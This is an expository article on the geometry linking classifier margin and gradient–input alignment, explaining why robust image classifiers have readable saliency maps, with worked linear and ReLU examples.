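# Margin and gradient–input alignment: geometric explanations of readable saliency maps in robust classifiers

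## What changes in a saliency map when a classifier becomes robust?

A saliency map shows how strongly an image classifier's output responds to each pixel of its input. For a normally trained neural network, the map looks mostly like static. If training also makes the network robust to small input changes designed to fool it, the map begins to show the outlines of the photographed object, even though the training objective contains no term for the map's appearance. Researchers described this effect in 2017 and 2018 and have since offered several explanations. One group uses only geometry, namely how far an image lies from the boundary between two classes and which way that boundary faces.

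### Logits and input gradients

An image is given to a classifier as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. This list is a point x in a space with one dimension per number, so a 32 by 32 colour image is a point in 3,072 dimensions. For each class i, the network computes a number z_i(x), called the logit, and it predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k), and training lowers the cross-entropy loss L = −log p_y, where y is the correct class.

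The gradient of a logit with respect to the input, ∇z_i(x), lists how fast that logit rises per unit of change in each pixel. It has the same shape as the image, so one can display it as an image, and the display is the saliency map. Studies differ in what they differentiate. Some use the logit of the predicted class, some the difference between two logits, some the loss. Differentiating the loss shows how these are related:

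∇L = −Σ_{j≠y} p_j (∇z_y − ∇z_j)

A loss gradient is thus a weighted sum of logit-difference gradients, with the largest weights on the most probable rival classes. With two classes, the loss gradient and the logit-difference gradient lie along the same line.

The gradient of a single logit is less reliable than the gradient of the loss. Adding the same function h(x) to every logit changes each logit's gradient by ∇h, which can be any pattern, but leaves the probabilities, loss and accuracy unchanged because the factor exp(h) cancels in the softmax. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), a work on image generation, cites a 2021 demonstration by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of standard classifiers allow such arbitrary changes, and recommends robust classifiers because the attacks used in their training depend on the gradients. That argument works for loss gradients, but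 it does not rule out the shift by h, because the attacks follow the loss gradient, which h does not change. The loss alone therefore does not explain why single-logit maps are readable in robust networks.

### Perturbations, margins and robust training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an image that changes the predicted class, often with no visible effect. The two common measures of its size are the ℓ2 norm (Euclidean length) and the ℓ∞ norm (the largest change to any single pixel value). Projected gradient descent, the standard search method, takes small steps along the loss gradient to increase the loss, and projects the result back whenever it is more than a permitted distance ε from the original image. An attack therefore uses the same gradient that a saliency map displays. For this reason, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) warn in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and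 Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that smoothing a noisy map before display may hide background pixels to which the network is sensitive.

The margin ρ(x) of a classifier F at an image x is the distance from x to the nearest point that F labels differently:

ρ(x) = inf { ‖e‖ : F(x + e) ≠ F(x) }

The decision boundary is the set of points where the classifier's predicted label changes. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) give this definition in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* and point out that it does not refer to the correct label, so misclassified and unlabelled images also have a margin.

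Adversarial training enlarges margins by training on the worst perturbation of each example within the permitted distance. It chooses the network's parameters θ to minimise the average over the training set of

max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ)

In practice, each training step uses an attack to find a harmful perturbation δ for each image in a batch, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. If the trained network correctly labels every input within ε of x, its margin at x is at least ε.

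A gradient penalty has the same aim but doesn't use perturbed images. It adds the squared length of the loss gradient to the objective, giving L + λ‖∇L‖², where λ sets the strength. Drucker and Le Cun introduced the method in 1992 as double backpropagation, and Ross and Doshi-Velez tested it as a defence. To first order, a perturbation of Euclidean length r can raise the loss by at most r‖∇L‖, so a shorter gradient lowers this limit.

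A short loss gradient does not guarantee a large margin. If a linear two-class network has a logit difference of 2 at x, and the gradient of that difference has length 4, the boundary lies 2/4 = 0.5 away. The other class has probability 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.119, so the loss gradient has length 0.119 × 4 ≈ 0.48. Multiplying both logits by 5 leaves the boundary in place but reduces the other class's probability to about 0.000045 and the length of the loss gradient to about 0.0009. Ross and Doshi-Velez observed this effect with defensive distillation, a method that divides the logits by a constant (50 in their tests) during training but not afterwards. On two of their three datasets, the loss gradients of distilled networks vanished and single-step attacks on them produced no perturbation. The same networks failed against perturbations computed on other models.

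### The observation

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) is the standard reference for how the maps change, although it is mainly about the accuracy lost when a classifier becomes robust. It compares the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with its classes merged into broad animal groups such as dog, bird and insect. The perturbations in training were small, with an ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 of 4/255, or four steps on a 256-level brightness scale. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features that a person would pick out, while the standard networks' gradients had no coherent pattern.

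The gradients were only rescaled and, for the photographs, clipped at three standard deviations, so the structure cannot come from smoothing. Rescaling removes the gradient's length, so viewers compare its direction, meaning the pattern of large and small, positive and negative entries. An explanation has to account for this pattern, and a proof that robust networks have shorter gradients would not do so.

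Tsipras and colleagues judged the maps by eye and called their experiments exploratory. They suggested that robust training makes a network invariant to changes that people also ignore, and that its features therefore match human vision better. This may well be right, but it does not explain why the gradient at a particular photograph should resemble that photograph.

Ross and Doshi-Velez had already reported that gradient penalties, like adversarial training, can produce smoother and more intelligible maps. They tested the penalties on MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and notMNIST, and their maps showed the gradient of the cross-entropy between a uniform guess and the network's prediction. They found the maps of adversarially trained networks only slightly better than those of standard ones, while Tsipras and colleagues found a larger improvement a year later. The difference is probably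 because Ross and Doshi-Velez trained against a single-step attack and averaged the loss on clean and perturbed images, whereas Tsipras and colleagues trained against the stronger iterated attack.

Constraining the network itself also works. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its outputs for any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs, |f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖. When the sign of f decides between two classes, reaching the boundary from x means changing f by |f(x)|, so the margin is at least |f(x)|. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2022), Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues trained such networks with a loss taken from optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another most efficiently. Their maps, which show the absolute value of the output's gradient, concentrated on the subject of ImageNet photographs. In an unconstrained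 network of the same type (ResNet-50), the strongest pixels often lay outside the subject. Etmann and colleagues note that Anil and colleagues had seen readable maps in Lipschitz-constrained networks in 2018 without explaining them.

Randomized smoothing instead replaces the network's output at x with the average output over many copies of x with added Gaussian noise. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that following a smoothed network's gradients gives much the same results as following those of an adversarially trained network. SmoothGrad, a popular technique for cleaning up saliency maps, averages the gradients at noisy copies of the image. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a SmoothGrad map is the exact saliency map of the smoothed classifier, not a sharper view of the original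 one.

Training a network to have aligned gradients can also make it more robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks on unperturbed images only, with an extra term that rewards each logit's gradient for pointing in a prescribed direction, such as from the image towards the mean image of that logit's class. The term depends only on the gradient's direction, not its length. The resulting networks were substantially more robust than standard ones. Since so many different procedures produce both robustness and aligned gradients, adversarial examples in training are unlikely to be the cause.

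### Three claims in the word "interpretable"

Papers call robust gradients "interpretable" or "perceptually aligned", but these terms do not always mean the same thing. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) criticized this inconsistency in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* and listed separate phenomena that share the name: gradients that highlight relevant features, networks that can generate images, and the sharpness of SmoothGrad maps. For geometric explanations, it helps to divide the phenomena slightly differently, into resemblance, relevance and the ability to generate images.

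A saliency map and its input image are both lists of numbers, so we can measure how closely the map resembles the image. Etmann and colleagues do this with the alignment α, which uses an inner product.

Relevance means that the map marks the pixels on which the decision depends. A map can be relevant without being readable, or readable without being relevant. For example, a linear classifier with logit difference ⟨w, x⟩ has the gradient w at every image. This gradient shows exactly how much each pixel counts, but one fixed picture cannot resemble every digit in a dataset. Conversely, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) recall in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* that Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient known for crisp pictures, partly reconstructs the image regardless of the network's decision. Serrurier and colleagues call this danger confirmation bias, since an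 explanation can make sense to people and still misrepresent the evidence behind the prediction. Testing relevance requires an intervention, such as deleting the marked pixels, retraining a network and measuring how far its accuracy falls.

A robust classifier's gradient can be used to draw features of a class into an image. Kaur and colleagues changed ImageNet images step by step along the gradient of a target class's logit, allowing a total ℓ2 change of 40 with pixel values between 0 and 1. For the usual 224 by 224 colour image, that is a root-mean-square change of about 0.10 per value, and it is 40 times the ℓ2 limit of 1 that Tsipras and colleagues used when training on their reduced ImageNet. The images only became grainier with a standard network, but took on features of the target class with an adversarially trained or smoothed one. These features sometimes lacked overall coherence.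 For example, one synthesised solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes. Heavier smoothing noise tended to produce one whole object, while lighter noise produced scattered parts.

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested this ability with 11 people. When the attack was made against a gradient-penalised network, participants identified 16.4 per cent of the altered MNIST digits as the attack's target digit, compared with 2.0 per cent for a standard network. On house numbers the gap was narrower, at 46.3 against 40.0 per cent. Participants also judged whether the network's mistakes looked unreasonable, but the differences had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, so the study is suggestive at most.

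Ganz and colleagues judge whether gradients are aligned by whether they can be used to draw, and much of the current practical interest is in this use. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* steers image generation with a robust classifier, and *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to find meaningful changes to an image. However, a gradient that is useful for drawing need not resemble the input image; one that turns a cat into a dog, for example, may not look like the cat.

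### Three families of explanation

One geometric explanation, from Etmann and colleagues, is that a larger margin brings the gradient closer to the direction of the image, strictly in linear classifiers and on average in deep ones. A related explanation, boundary tilting, is that the noise in a standard classifier's gradients comes from a decision boundary that leans towards directions in which the data vary little.

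Manifold explanations are based on the assumption that natural images occupy a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values. On this account, robust training confines the gradient to directions along that surface. Kim and colleagues proposed an early version that takes its mechanism from boundary tilting. Srinivas and colleagues narrowed the surface to the part of the image that carries information about the class, and proved a theorem about robustness to noise that moves an image off the surface.

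According to score explanations, the gradient of a robust classifier approximates the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the data's probability density. Diffusion models estimate the score to generate images. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) derives a gradient-alignment result for training on noisy copies of the data and presents it as evidence that robust learning has generative properties.

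The geometric explanations need no model of how images are distributed. The margin is defined using only a classifier and a point, so it applies equally to a photograph, a frame of static or a row of a spreadsheet. Boundary tilting depends on the data's variance along each direction, but it requires neither a density nor a surface. This matters most where a surface is hard to find. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) study settings where the training points are too few to trace a surface, or where no continuous surface exists, as with modular addition. They prove that under a norm constraint, the classifier with the lowest training loss has logit gradients at each training input that are all multiples of that input.

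## Why do margin and alignment coincide in a linear classifier?

Etmann and colleagues begin with a linear classifier for two classes. Its gradient is the same at every image and its decision boundary is flat, so elementary geometry gives the margin exactly, and this margin equals the alignment.

### The identity and its proof

Let ⟨w, x⟩ be the difference between the two logits at x, where w is a fixed, nonzero vector with one weight per pixel value. The sign of ⟨w, x⟩ decides the label, and the gradient of the logit difference with respect to x is w. The decision boundary, where ⟨w, x⟩ = 0, is a hyperplane through the origin and perpendicular to w.

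Suppose that ⟨w, x⟩ is positive. To change the label, a perturbation e has to bring the logit difference down to zero or below, which means

−⟨w, e⟩ ≥ ⟨w, x⟩

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side is at most ‖w‖·‖e‖, so e must have a length of at least ⟨w, x⟩/‖w‖. The perturbation

e = −(⟨w, x⟩/‖w‖²) w

has exactly this length. It ends on the boundary, and the smallest further step crosses it. Reversing the signs covers the case where ⟨w, x⟩ is negative. Writing δ for the angle between x and w, we get

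ρ(x) = |⟨w, x⟩| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos δ|

All lengths here are Euclidean, and another norm would change the formula. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already used the expression for e to build an attack. The attack replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, takes the step e, and repeats until the label changes. Each step is calculated only to reach the boundary, so the attack lengthens the final perturbation by 2 per cent to cross it.

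The alignment of an image with its saliency map is

α(x) = |⟨x, ∇z_i(x)⟩| / ‖∇z_i(x)‖

where i is the predicted class. If the two logits are ½⟨w, x⟩ and −½⟨w, x⟩, both gradients are multiples of w, and α(x) is again |⟨w, x⟩|/‖w‖. On their conference slides, Etmann and colleagues describe the equality as holding "by construction", and it would be a mistake to read it as a discovery about images. The useful part is the form ‖x‖·|cos δ|. Once the image is fixed, so is ‖x‖, and a linear classifier can gain margin only by turning its gradient towards the line through the image and the origin.

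The image x appears in the formula because a linear classifier without a bias has a boundary that passes through the origin. The vector x therefore runs from a point on the boundary to the image, so the margin is at most ‖x‖. It equals ‖x‖ when x is perpendicular to the boundary.

A two-pixel image x = (4, 3) has length 5. With w = (3, 4), the logit difference is 24 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the margin is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96. The shortest perturbation that brings the logit difference to zero is (−2.88, −3.84), which moves the image to (1.12, −0.84). With w = (4, −3), the logit difference is 7, the margin is 1.4 and the cosine is 0.28. The gradient makes an angle of about 16 degrees with the image in the first case and about 74 degrees in the second.

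Shortening the gradient changes neither the margin nor the cosine. For example, the weights (0.3, 0.4) give the same margin of 4.8 and the same cosine as (3, 4). Noack (2020) therefore overstates the result by writing that Etmann and colleagues showed, for linear models, that Lipschitz regularization causes gradients to align with the input images. A penalty on the size of w may also rotate w when it competes with a training loss, but showing this would require a separate argument about training, because the identity applies to a classifier that is already given.

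The formula also shows how small the margin is when the gradient is unrelated to the image. In n dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(πn)) with any fixed vector, which is 0.014 for a 32 by 32 colour image and 0.0021 for a 224 by 224 one. A linear classifier with random weights therefore has a margin of about 0.2 per cent of the length of the larger image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report margins divided by ‖x‖, which would equal the absolute cosine in a linear classifier without a bias. The averages were 0.023 and 0.030 for two standard CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.0027 and 0.0019 for two ImageNet networks. These networks are not linear, so the figures are not cosines, but the ImageNet margins are about as small as those of a random linear classifier.

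### Which gradient the identity needs

With three or more classes, the identity no longer holds for the gradient of a single logit. Let class i have the logit ⟨w_i, x⟩. The boundary between the predicted class i and a rival j is where ⟨w_i − w_j, x⟩ = 0, and the distance to it is |⟨w_i − w_j, x⟩|/‖w_i − w_j‖. The margin is the smallest of these distances. It equals the binarized alignment α†, which Etmann and colleagues define like α, but with the gradient of the difference between the logits of the predicted class and its nearest rival.

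Suppose that three classes have the weights (3, 4), (−1, 7) and (0, 0). At x = (4, 3) their logits are 24, 17 and 0, so the classifier predicts the first class. The first class's weights differ from the second's by (4, −3) and from the third's by (3, 4), so the boundaries with those classes lie at distances of 1.4 and 4.8. The margin and the binarized alignment α† are therefore both 1.4, while the alignment α computed from the first logit alone is 4.8. A single-logit map can thus closely resemble the image even when a boundary is near. This is again due to the ambiguity of single-logit gradients, since adding the same linear function to all the logits changes α but not α†.

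### Adding a bias

Practical linear classifiers usually add a constant b, the bias, to the logit difference. The boundary becomes the set where ⟨w, x⟩ + b = 0, and it no longer has to pass through the origin. The proof goes through with ⟨w, x⟩ + b in place of ⟨w, x⟩, so the margin is

ρ(x) = |⟨w, x⟩ + b| / ‖w‖

Adding a bias leaves the gradient equal to w, so the alignment is still |⟨w, x⟩|/‖w‖. For x = (4, 3) and w = (3, 4), a bias of 6 raises the margin to 6 and a bias of −14 lowers it to 2, while the alignment stays at 4.8.

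Etmann and colleagues offer two ways to reconnect the quantities. The first is a bound, which follows from the triangle inequality:

ρ(x) ≤ α(x) + |b| / ‖w‖

The added term is the distance from the origin to the boundary. With b = 6, the bound is exact (4.8 + 1.2 = 6) because the bias and ⟨w, x⟩ have the same sign. With b = −14, the bound is 7.6 but the true margin is 2. For explaining saliency maps, the inequality is more useful as α(x) ≥ ρ(x) − |b|/‖w‖. A large margin guarantees some alignment only if the image is farther from the boundary than the origin is, and the alignment is then at least the difference between those two distances.

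Walker and colleagues use the same geometry to find the largest possible margin at one image. If |b|/‖w‖ is at most λ, no linear model can have a margin above ‖x‖ + λ. A model reaches this value only if w is parallel to x and the bias is at its limit, with the sign that moves the boundary away from x. They argue that weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, keeps the bias within such a limit. Without a limit, a large margin does not require close alignment. With w = (4, −3) and b = 100, the margin at (4, 3) is 107/5 = 21.4, more than four times the length of the image, although the cosine is still 0.28. A classifier that must put a second class on the other side of the boundary cannot move the boundary away so freely, but this restriction comes from the data, not from the angle between gradient and image.

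The second repair keeps the equality and moves the point. Define

ξ = x + (b/‖w‖²) w

Then ⟨w, ξ⟩ = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, so ρ(x) = α(ξ). For b = 6, ξ is (4.72, 3.96) and its alignment is 30/5 = 6, which equals the margin of x. The shift from x to ξ is the same for every image and is equivalent to moving the origin to the nearest point on the decision boundary. However, ξ mixes the image with the gradient w, so when the bias is large, ξ can resemble w mainly because it contains so much of w.

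Appending a constant pixel of value 1 to each image and treating the bias b as its weight makes the logit difference linear. However, the margin formula then gives too small a value, because it includes changes to the constant pixel, which an attacker cannot make. For x = (−4, 3), w = (3, 4) and b = 24, it gives 24/√601 ≈ 0.98, while the true margin is 4.8.

### Moving the origin

The last classifier is the first one with all the data shifted by (−8, 0). The shift moves the image (4, 3) to (−4, 3) and would lower every logit difference by 24, but a bias of 24 cancels this. Every image therefore keeps its label and its distance from the boundary. For the image now at (−4, 3), however, ⟨w, x⟩ is −12 + 12 = 0, so the alignment falls from 4.8 to zero.

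Other shifts produce other values. In each row below the weights are (3, 4), and the bias compensates for the shift.

| Shift | Image | Bias | Margin ρ | Alignment α | Absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (4, 3) | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| (4, −3) | (8, 0) | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.60 |
| (−8, 0) | (−4, 3) | 24 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 5) | (6, 8) | −26 | 4.8 | 10 | 1 |

The shift by (4, −3) moves the image parallel to the boundary. It requires no bias and leaves the alignment unchanged, but it lengthens the image vector, which lowers the cosine. The same classifier, at the same distance from the same image, can have a gradient perpendicular or parallel to the image, depending on where zero brightness lies. The margin does not change because it depends only on the distance between points.

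In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) applied this construction to a neural network with three layers of 1,024 units, trained on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate, which gave a second network with the same weights, predictions and accuracy (98.3 per cent). The two networks had identical gradients, but multiplying the gradient by the input, pixel by pixel, produced different maps.

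The entries of such a product map sum to ⟨x, ∇z_i(x)⟩, the inner product in the alignment, although Kindermans and colleagues did not measure alignment. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the black background of a digit is zero, so the inner product depends only on the gradient over the strokes. After the subtraction, the strokes are zero and the background is −1, so it depends only on the gradient over the background. Using a shift of at most 0.3 per pixel, which kept the digit visible, Kindermans and colleagues also made a product map show a hand-drawn cat.

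Common software packages assign zero to different pixel values. Users of the pre-trained ImageNet models in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, subtract a mean for each colour channel (0.485 for red) and divide by a standard deviation (0.229 for red). Zero is then a medium grey, while black has a red value of about −2.1 and white about 2.2. Subtracting the mean only moves the origin. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies distances, and therefore margins, by about 4.4, but it barely changes angles because the three channels' standard deviations are nearly equal.

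Etmann and colleagues concede that alignment depends on colour space, shifts and normalization. They also note that on MNIST, regions of zero-valued pixels contribute nothing to the inner product, even where the saliency map marks the absence of a stroke as relevant. They still expect alignment and interpretability to rise together for most types of image data. That may hold within one fixed encoding, but it cannot hold across encodings, because a person sees the same photograph and saliency map whichever pixel value is encoded as zero. A shift that takes the alignment from 4.8 to zero therefore leaves the map just as readable.

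Some of this dependence can be removed. Etmann and colleagues note that for an image of length 1, with image and gradient both centred on zero, the alignment is the absolute value of the Pearson correlation between image and gradient. This correlation stays the same if every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount, but changes if the shift differs from pixel to pixel, as it does when one subtracts the average image of a dataset.

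A version of the identity that uses two images avoids the origin altogether. Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, take an image x₁ from one class and x₀ from the other, and count a margin as negative if the classifier gets the image wrong. With a positive logit difference for the class of x₁, the two margins are (⟨w, x₁⟩ + b)/‖w‖ and −(⟨w, x₀⟩ + b)/‖w‖. The bias cancels when they are added:

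ρ(x₁) + ρ(x₀) = ⟨w, x₁ − x₀⟩ / ‖w‖ = ‖x₁ − x₀‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and x₁ − x₀. For w = (3, 4), x₁ = (4, 3) and x₀ = (0, −5), the margins are 4.8 and 4, and their sum of 8.8 is the length of (4, 8) times a cosine of 0.984. Shifting both images changes none of these numbers.

This version, however, predicts that the gradient should resemble the difference between two images of opposite classes, which need not look like either image. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues prefer this prediction. In their example, a map for telling a 3 from a 5 should mark only the upper part of the digit, since the lower halves are alike, whereas a map that marks the whole digit would align better with the input. The two predictions agree on their test problem, two concentric spheres around the origin with radii of 1 and 1.3. The most robust classifier for this problem has gradients that run along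 the radius, parallel both to the input and to the shortest path to the other class. If the spheres were centred elsewhere, only the alignment with the shortest path would remain.

### One gradient for all images

A linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so that gradient cannot be parallel to all of them. In a computer vision lecture, Johnson (2019) describes the weights as one template per category and gives horses as an example of a category with too many modes for a single template to capture. One template for both horses facing left and horses facing right will match neither very well.

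A single weight vector cannot align closely with many perpendicular images. If k images are mutually perpendicular, the squares of their cosines with any one vector add up to at most 1. For example, the perpendicular images (−3, 4) and (4, 3) have cosines of 0.28 and 0.96 with the weights (3, 4), and the squares add up to exactly 1. Aligning the weights more closely with one of these images therefore makes them less aligned with the other. With 100 perpendicular images, the root-mean-square cosine cannot exceed 0.1.

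The identity therefore implies that, when two linear classifiers are compared on the same image, the one with the larger margin has a gradient at a smaller angle to that image. Across different images, a larger margin need not mean a smaller angle, because the margin also grows with the length of the image vector. For example, doubling (4, 3) to (8, 6) doubles the margin to 9.6 but leaves the cosine at 0.96.

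A classifier can have a large margin and high alignment without being useful. With weights (1, 1) and no bias, the margin at (4, 3) is 7/√2 ≈ 4.95 and the cosine is 0.99, compared with 4.8 and 0.96 for weights (3, 4) and no bias. But the classifier with weights (1, 1) gives the same label to every image whose pixel values are positive. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues count the margin of a misclassified image as negative so that such a classifier does not count as robust.

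## Does the link survive in deep networks?

Many deep networks are piecewise linear because their hidden units apply the rectified linear unit, relu(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Almost every image lies in a region where no unit switches on or off, and within that region every logit is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. Etmann and colleagues use this structure to extend the linear result to deep networks. They obtain an equality for networks without biases and an inequality for the rest, but both concern an estimate of the margin rather than the margin itself.

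### The linearized margin

The exact margin of a deep network is usually too expensive to compute. One can estimate it by extending the affine function at x to the whole space and measuring the distance to the boundary of that simpler classifier. If i is the predicted class, this linearized margin is

ρ̃(x) = min_{j≠i} [z_i(x) − z_j(x)] / ‖∇z_i(x) − ∇z_j(x)‖

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) had already used such a linearization in a training loss that penalises images too close to the boundary. The linearized distance to the boundary is also the length of the first step in the DeepFool attack.

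Lemma 1 of Etmann and colleagues gives a sufficient condition for the estimate to be exact. Let l(x) be the radius of the largest ball around x in which all logits are affine. If l(x) ≥ ρ(x), then ρ̃(x) = ρ(x). The nearest differently labelled point then lies within the ball, where the network is an affine classifier and its margin at x is the distance from x to the nearest flat boundary with a rival class.

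A network with two pixels, three hidden units and no biases shows how the estimate can fail. Let the difference between its two logits be

f(x) = 2 relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₁ + x₂) − 3 relu(x₂ − x₁)

At x = (4, 3) the units equal 1, 7 and 0, so f is 9. The gradient is (3, −1), with length √10, so ρ̃ is 9/√10 ≈ 2.85. But two of the units change state at the line x₁ = x₂, which is 0.71 away. Beyond that line f equals 4x₁ − 2x₂ and falls more steeply. The nearest boundary point is (2, 4), so the true margin is √5 ≈ 2.24.

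The estimate can also be too small. For a one-pixel image t with logit difference f(t) = t + 3 relu(t − 2), the logit difference at t = 3 is 6 and the slope is 4, so ρ̃ = 1.5. The actual distance to the boundary, which is at t = 0, is 3.

Lemma 1 is awkward to apply because its condition contains the unknown margin. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) gives a checkable version, which uses the distance from x to the nearest hyperplane where a hidden unit switches on or off. If ρ̃ is no larger than this distance, ρ̃ equals the true margin. Otherwise, this distance is a lower bound on the margin.

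Croce and colleagues tested normally trained networks on images of handwritten digits, traffic signs and clothing, and the condition held for at most 1.12 per cent of test images. They then added a training term that pushes both the switching hyperplanes and the decision boundary away from the training images. With this term, the condition held for 99.97 per cent of the traffic signs in a network with one hidden layer, but for at most 0.09 per cent of any dataset in convolutional networks, the standard type for images.

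Lemma 1 therefore rarely applies to the networks people use. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that practical networks typically violate its condition. They rely on ρ̃ as an approximation, and their measurements on trained networks support doing so.

### From many classes to two

The linearized margin singles out one rival class j, the one that attains the minimum. Etmann and colleagues keep i and j fixed and study the two-class classifier given by the sign of

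z†(y) = z_i(y) − z_j(y)

The two-class classifier's gradient at x, written g†, is the binarized saliency map, and α†(x) = |⟨x, g†⟩|/‖g†‖. At x, this classifier has the same linearized margin as the full network. Its true margin is at least as large as the full network's, and may be larger because in the full network a perturbed input can enter a third class before it reaches the boundary with j.

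The class with the second-largest logit is not always the nearest rival. Suppose one rival's logit is 1 below the predicted class's, and the gradient of this difference has length 0.5, while another's is 5 below, with a gradient of length 5. The estimated distances are 1/0.5 = 2 and 5/5 = 1, so the second rival is nearer. Finding the nearest rival j requires one gradient per class, or 1,000 gradients for each image in the full ImageNet task.

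Etmann and colleagues also interpret the ordinary saliency map, ∇z_i, as showing what makes x a member of its predicted class, while the binarized map, g†, shows what sets x apart from the closest other class. Because single-logit gradients are ambiguous, the theory has to start from α† and deal with α afterwards.

### Networks without biases

Linearity is more than the equality of margin and alignment requires. A function f is one-homogeneous if f(ax) = a f(x) for every positive a. Differentiating both sides with respect to a, and then setting a = 1, gives Euler's theorem:

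⟨∇f(x), x⟩ = f(x)

If all logits are one-homogeneous, then so is z†, and the numerator of the linearized margin becomes an inner product:

ρ̃(x) = z†(x)/‖g†‖ = ⟨x, g†⟩/‖g†‖ = α†(x)

The last step needs no absolute value because the predicted class has the larger logit. Etmann and colleagues prove Euler's theorem for functions that are continuously differentiable away from the origin. ReLU networks are not, but the argument above only requires a derivative at x, which they have at almost every image. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that versions of the theorem also cover the remaining points.

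A ReLU network without biases is one-homogeneous because each of its layers is. Multiplying an image by a positive number *a* multiplies every weighted sum in the first layer by *a*. The signs of these sums don't change, so the same units stay on and their outputs are also multiplied by *a*. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the logits. Max pooling and average pooling, which replace a group of values with their maximum or mean, also scale this way. So do leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant, and skip connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later one.

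The three-unit network above has no biases, so ⟨x, ∇f(x)⟩ = 4·3 − 3·1 = 9 = f(x). Its alignment is therefore 2.85, which equals ρ̃ but exceeds the true margin of 2.24. Homogeneity guarantees that the alignment equals ρ̃, even when ρ̃ is a poor estimate of the margin.

One-homogeneity also limits how robust a classifier can be. If a point y has a different label from x, then so does every point ty with t > 0, and these points come arbitrarily close to the origin. So if the classifier uses at least two labels, the margin of any image x is at most ‖x‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, α† is also at most ‖x‖.

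Few people train networks without biases, but removing them lowers accuracy only slightly. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) removed the biases from three ImageNet architectures and retrained them. Top-5 accuracy fell from 79.21 to 78.54 per cent for AlexNet, from 90.44 to 90.25 for VGG16 and from 92.56 to 91.12 for a ResNet-50 variant.

Hesse and colleagues also show how far ordinary networks are from being homogeneous. Differentiating f(ax) = a f(x) with respect to x shows that a one-homogeneous function has the same gradient at ax as at x, so dimming an image should not change its saliency map. They compared the product of image and gradient with Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the gradient over all dimmed versions of the image before multiplying by the image. In networks without biases, the two differed by at most 1.2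 per cent on average, which is numerical error, but in networks with biases they differed by 79 to 98 per cent.

### The bias term

Biases break the homogeneity in a way that is easy to isolate. If one multiplies the image and all the biases by a, every layer's output is again multiplied by a. The logit is thus one-homogeneous in the combined list (x, b), where b holds all the biases, and Euler's theorem for this longer list gives

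z_i(x) = ⟨x, ∇_x z_i(x)⟩ + β_i(x), with β_i(x) = ⟨b, ∇_b z_i(x)⟩

This is Theorem 1 of Etmann and colleagues. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) state the same decomposition in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, where they also treat the biases as extra inputs.

The bias term β_i is the constant in the affine function that the network applies around x. It stays the same within a region and changes from one region to the next. For example, z = 2 relu(x₁ − 1) + 3 equals 2x₁ + 1 when x₁ > 1, so β = 1 there, and equals 3 when x₁ < 1, where β = 3. Moving the origin can remove the bias from a linear classifier, but no single shift of the data removes it from every region of a deep network.

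The biases in b include more than the parameters called biases. Batch normalization, a common layer that rescales the values inside a network, subtracts a stored average from each value, and this average counts as an implicit bias. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that implicit biases are often much larger than explicit ones. They also extended the decomposition to smooth activation functions by approximating each function with its tangent and counting the tangent's constant term as another bias.

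Whether the bias term matters depends partly on the size of the input. Since z(ax; b) = a z(x; b/a), multiplying an image by a has the same effect on the gradient as dividing all the biases by a. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that, in networks with random weights, the gradient at a long enough image vector is very likely to be close to that of the same network with its biases set to zero. This result does not carry over directly to trained networks, because training can adjust the biases to the range of pixel values in the data.

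### What the bounds guarantee

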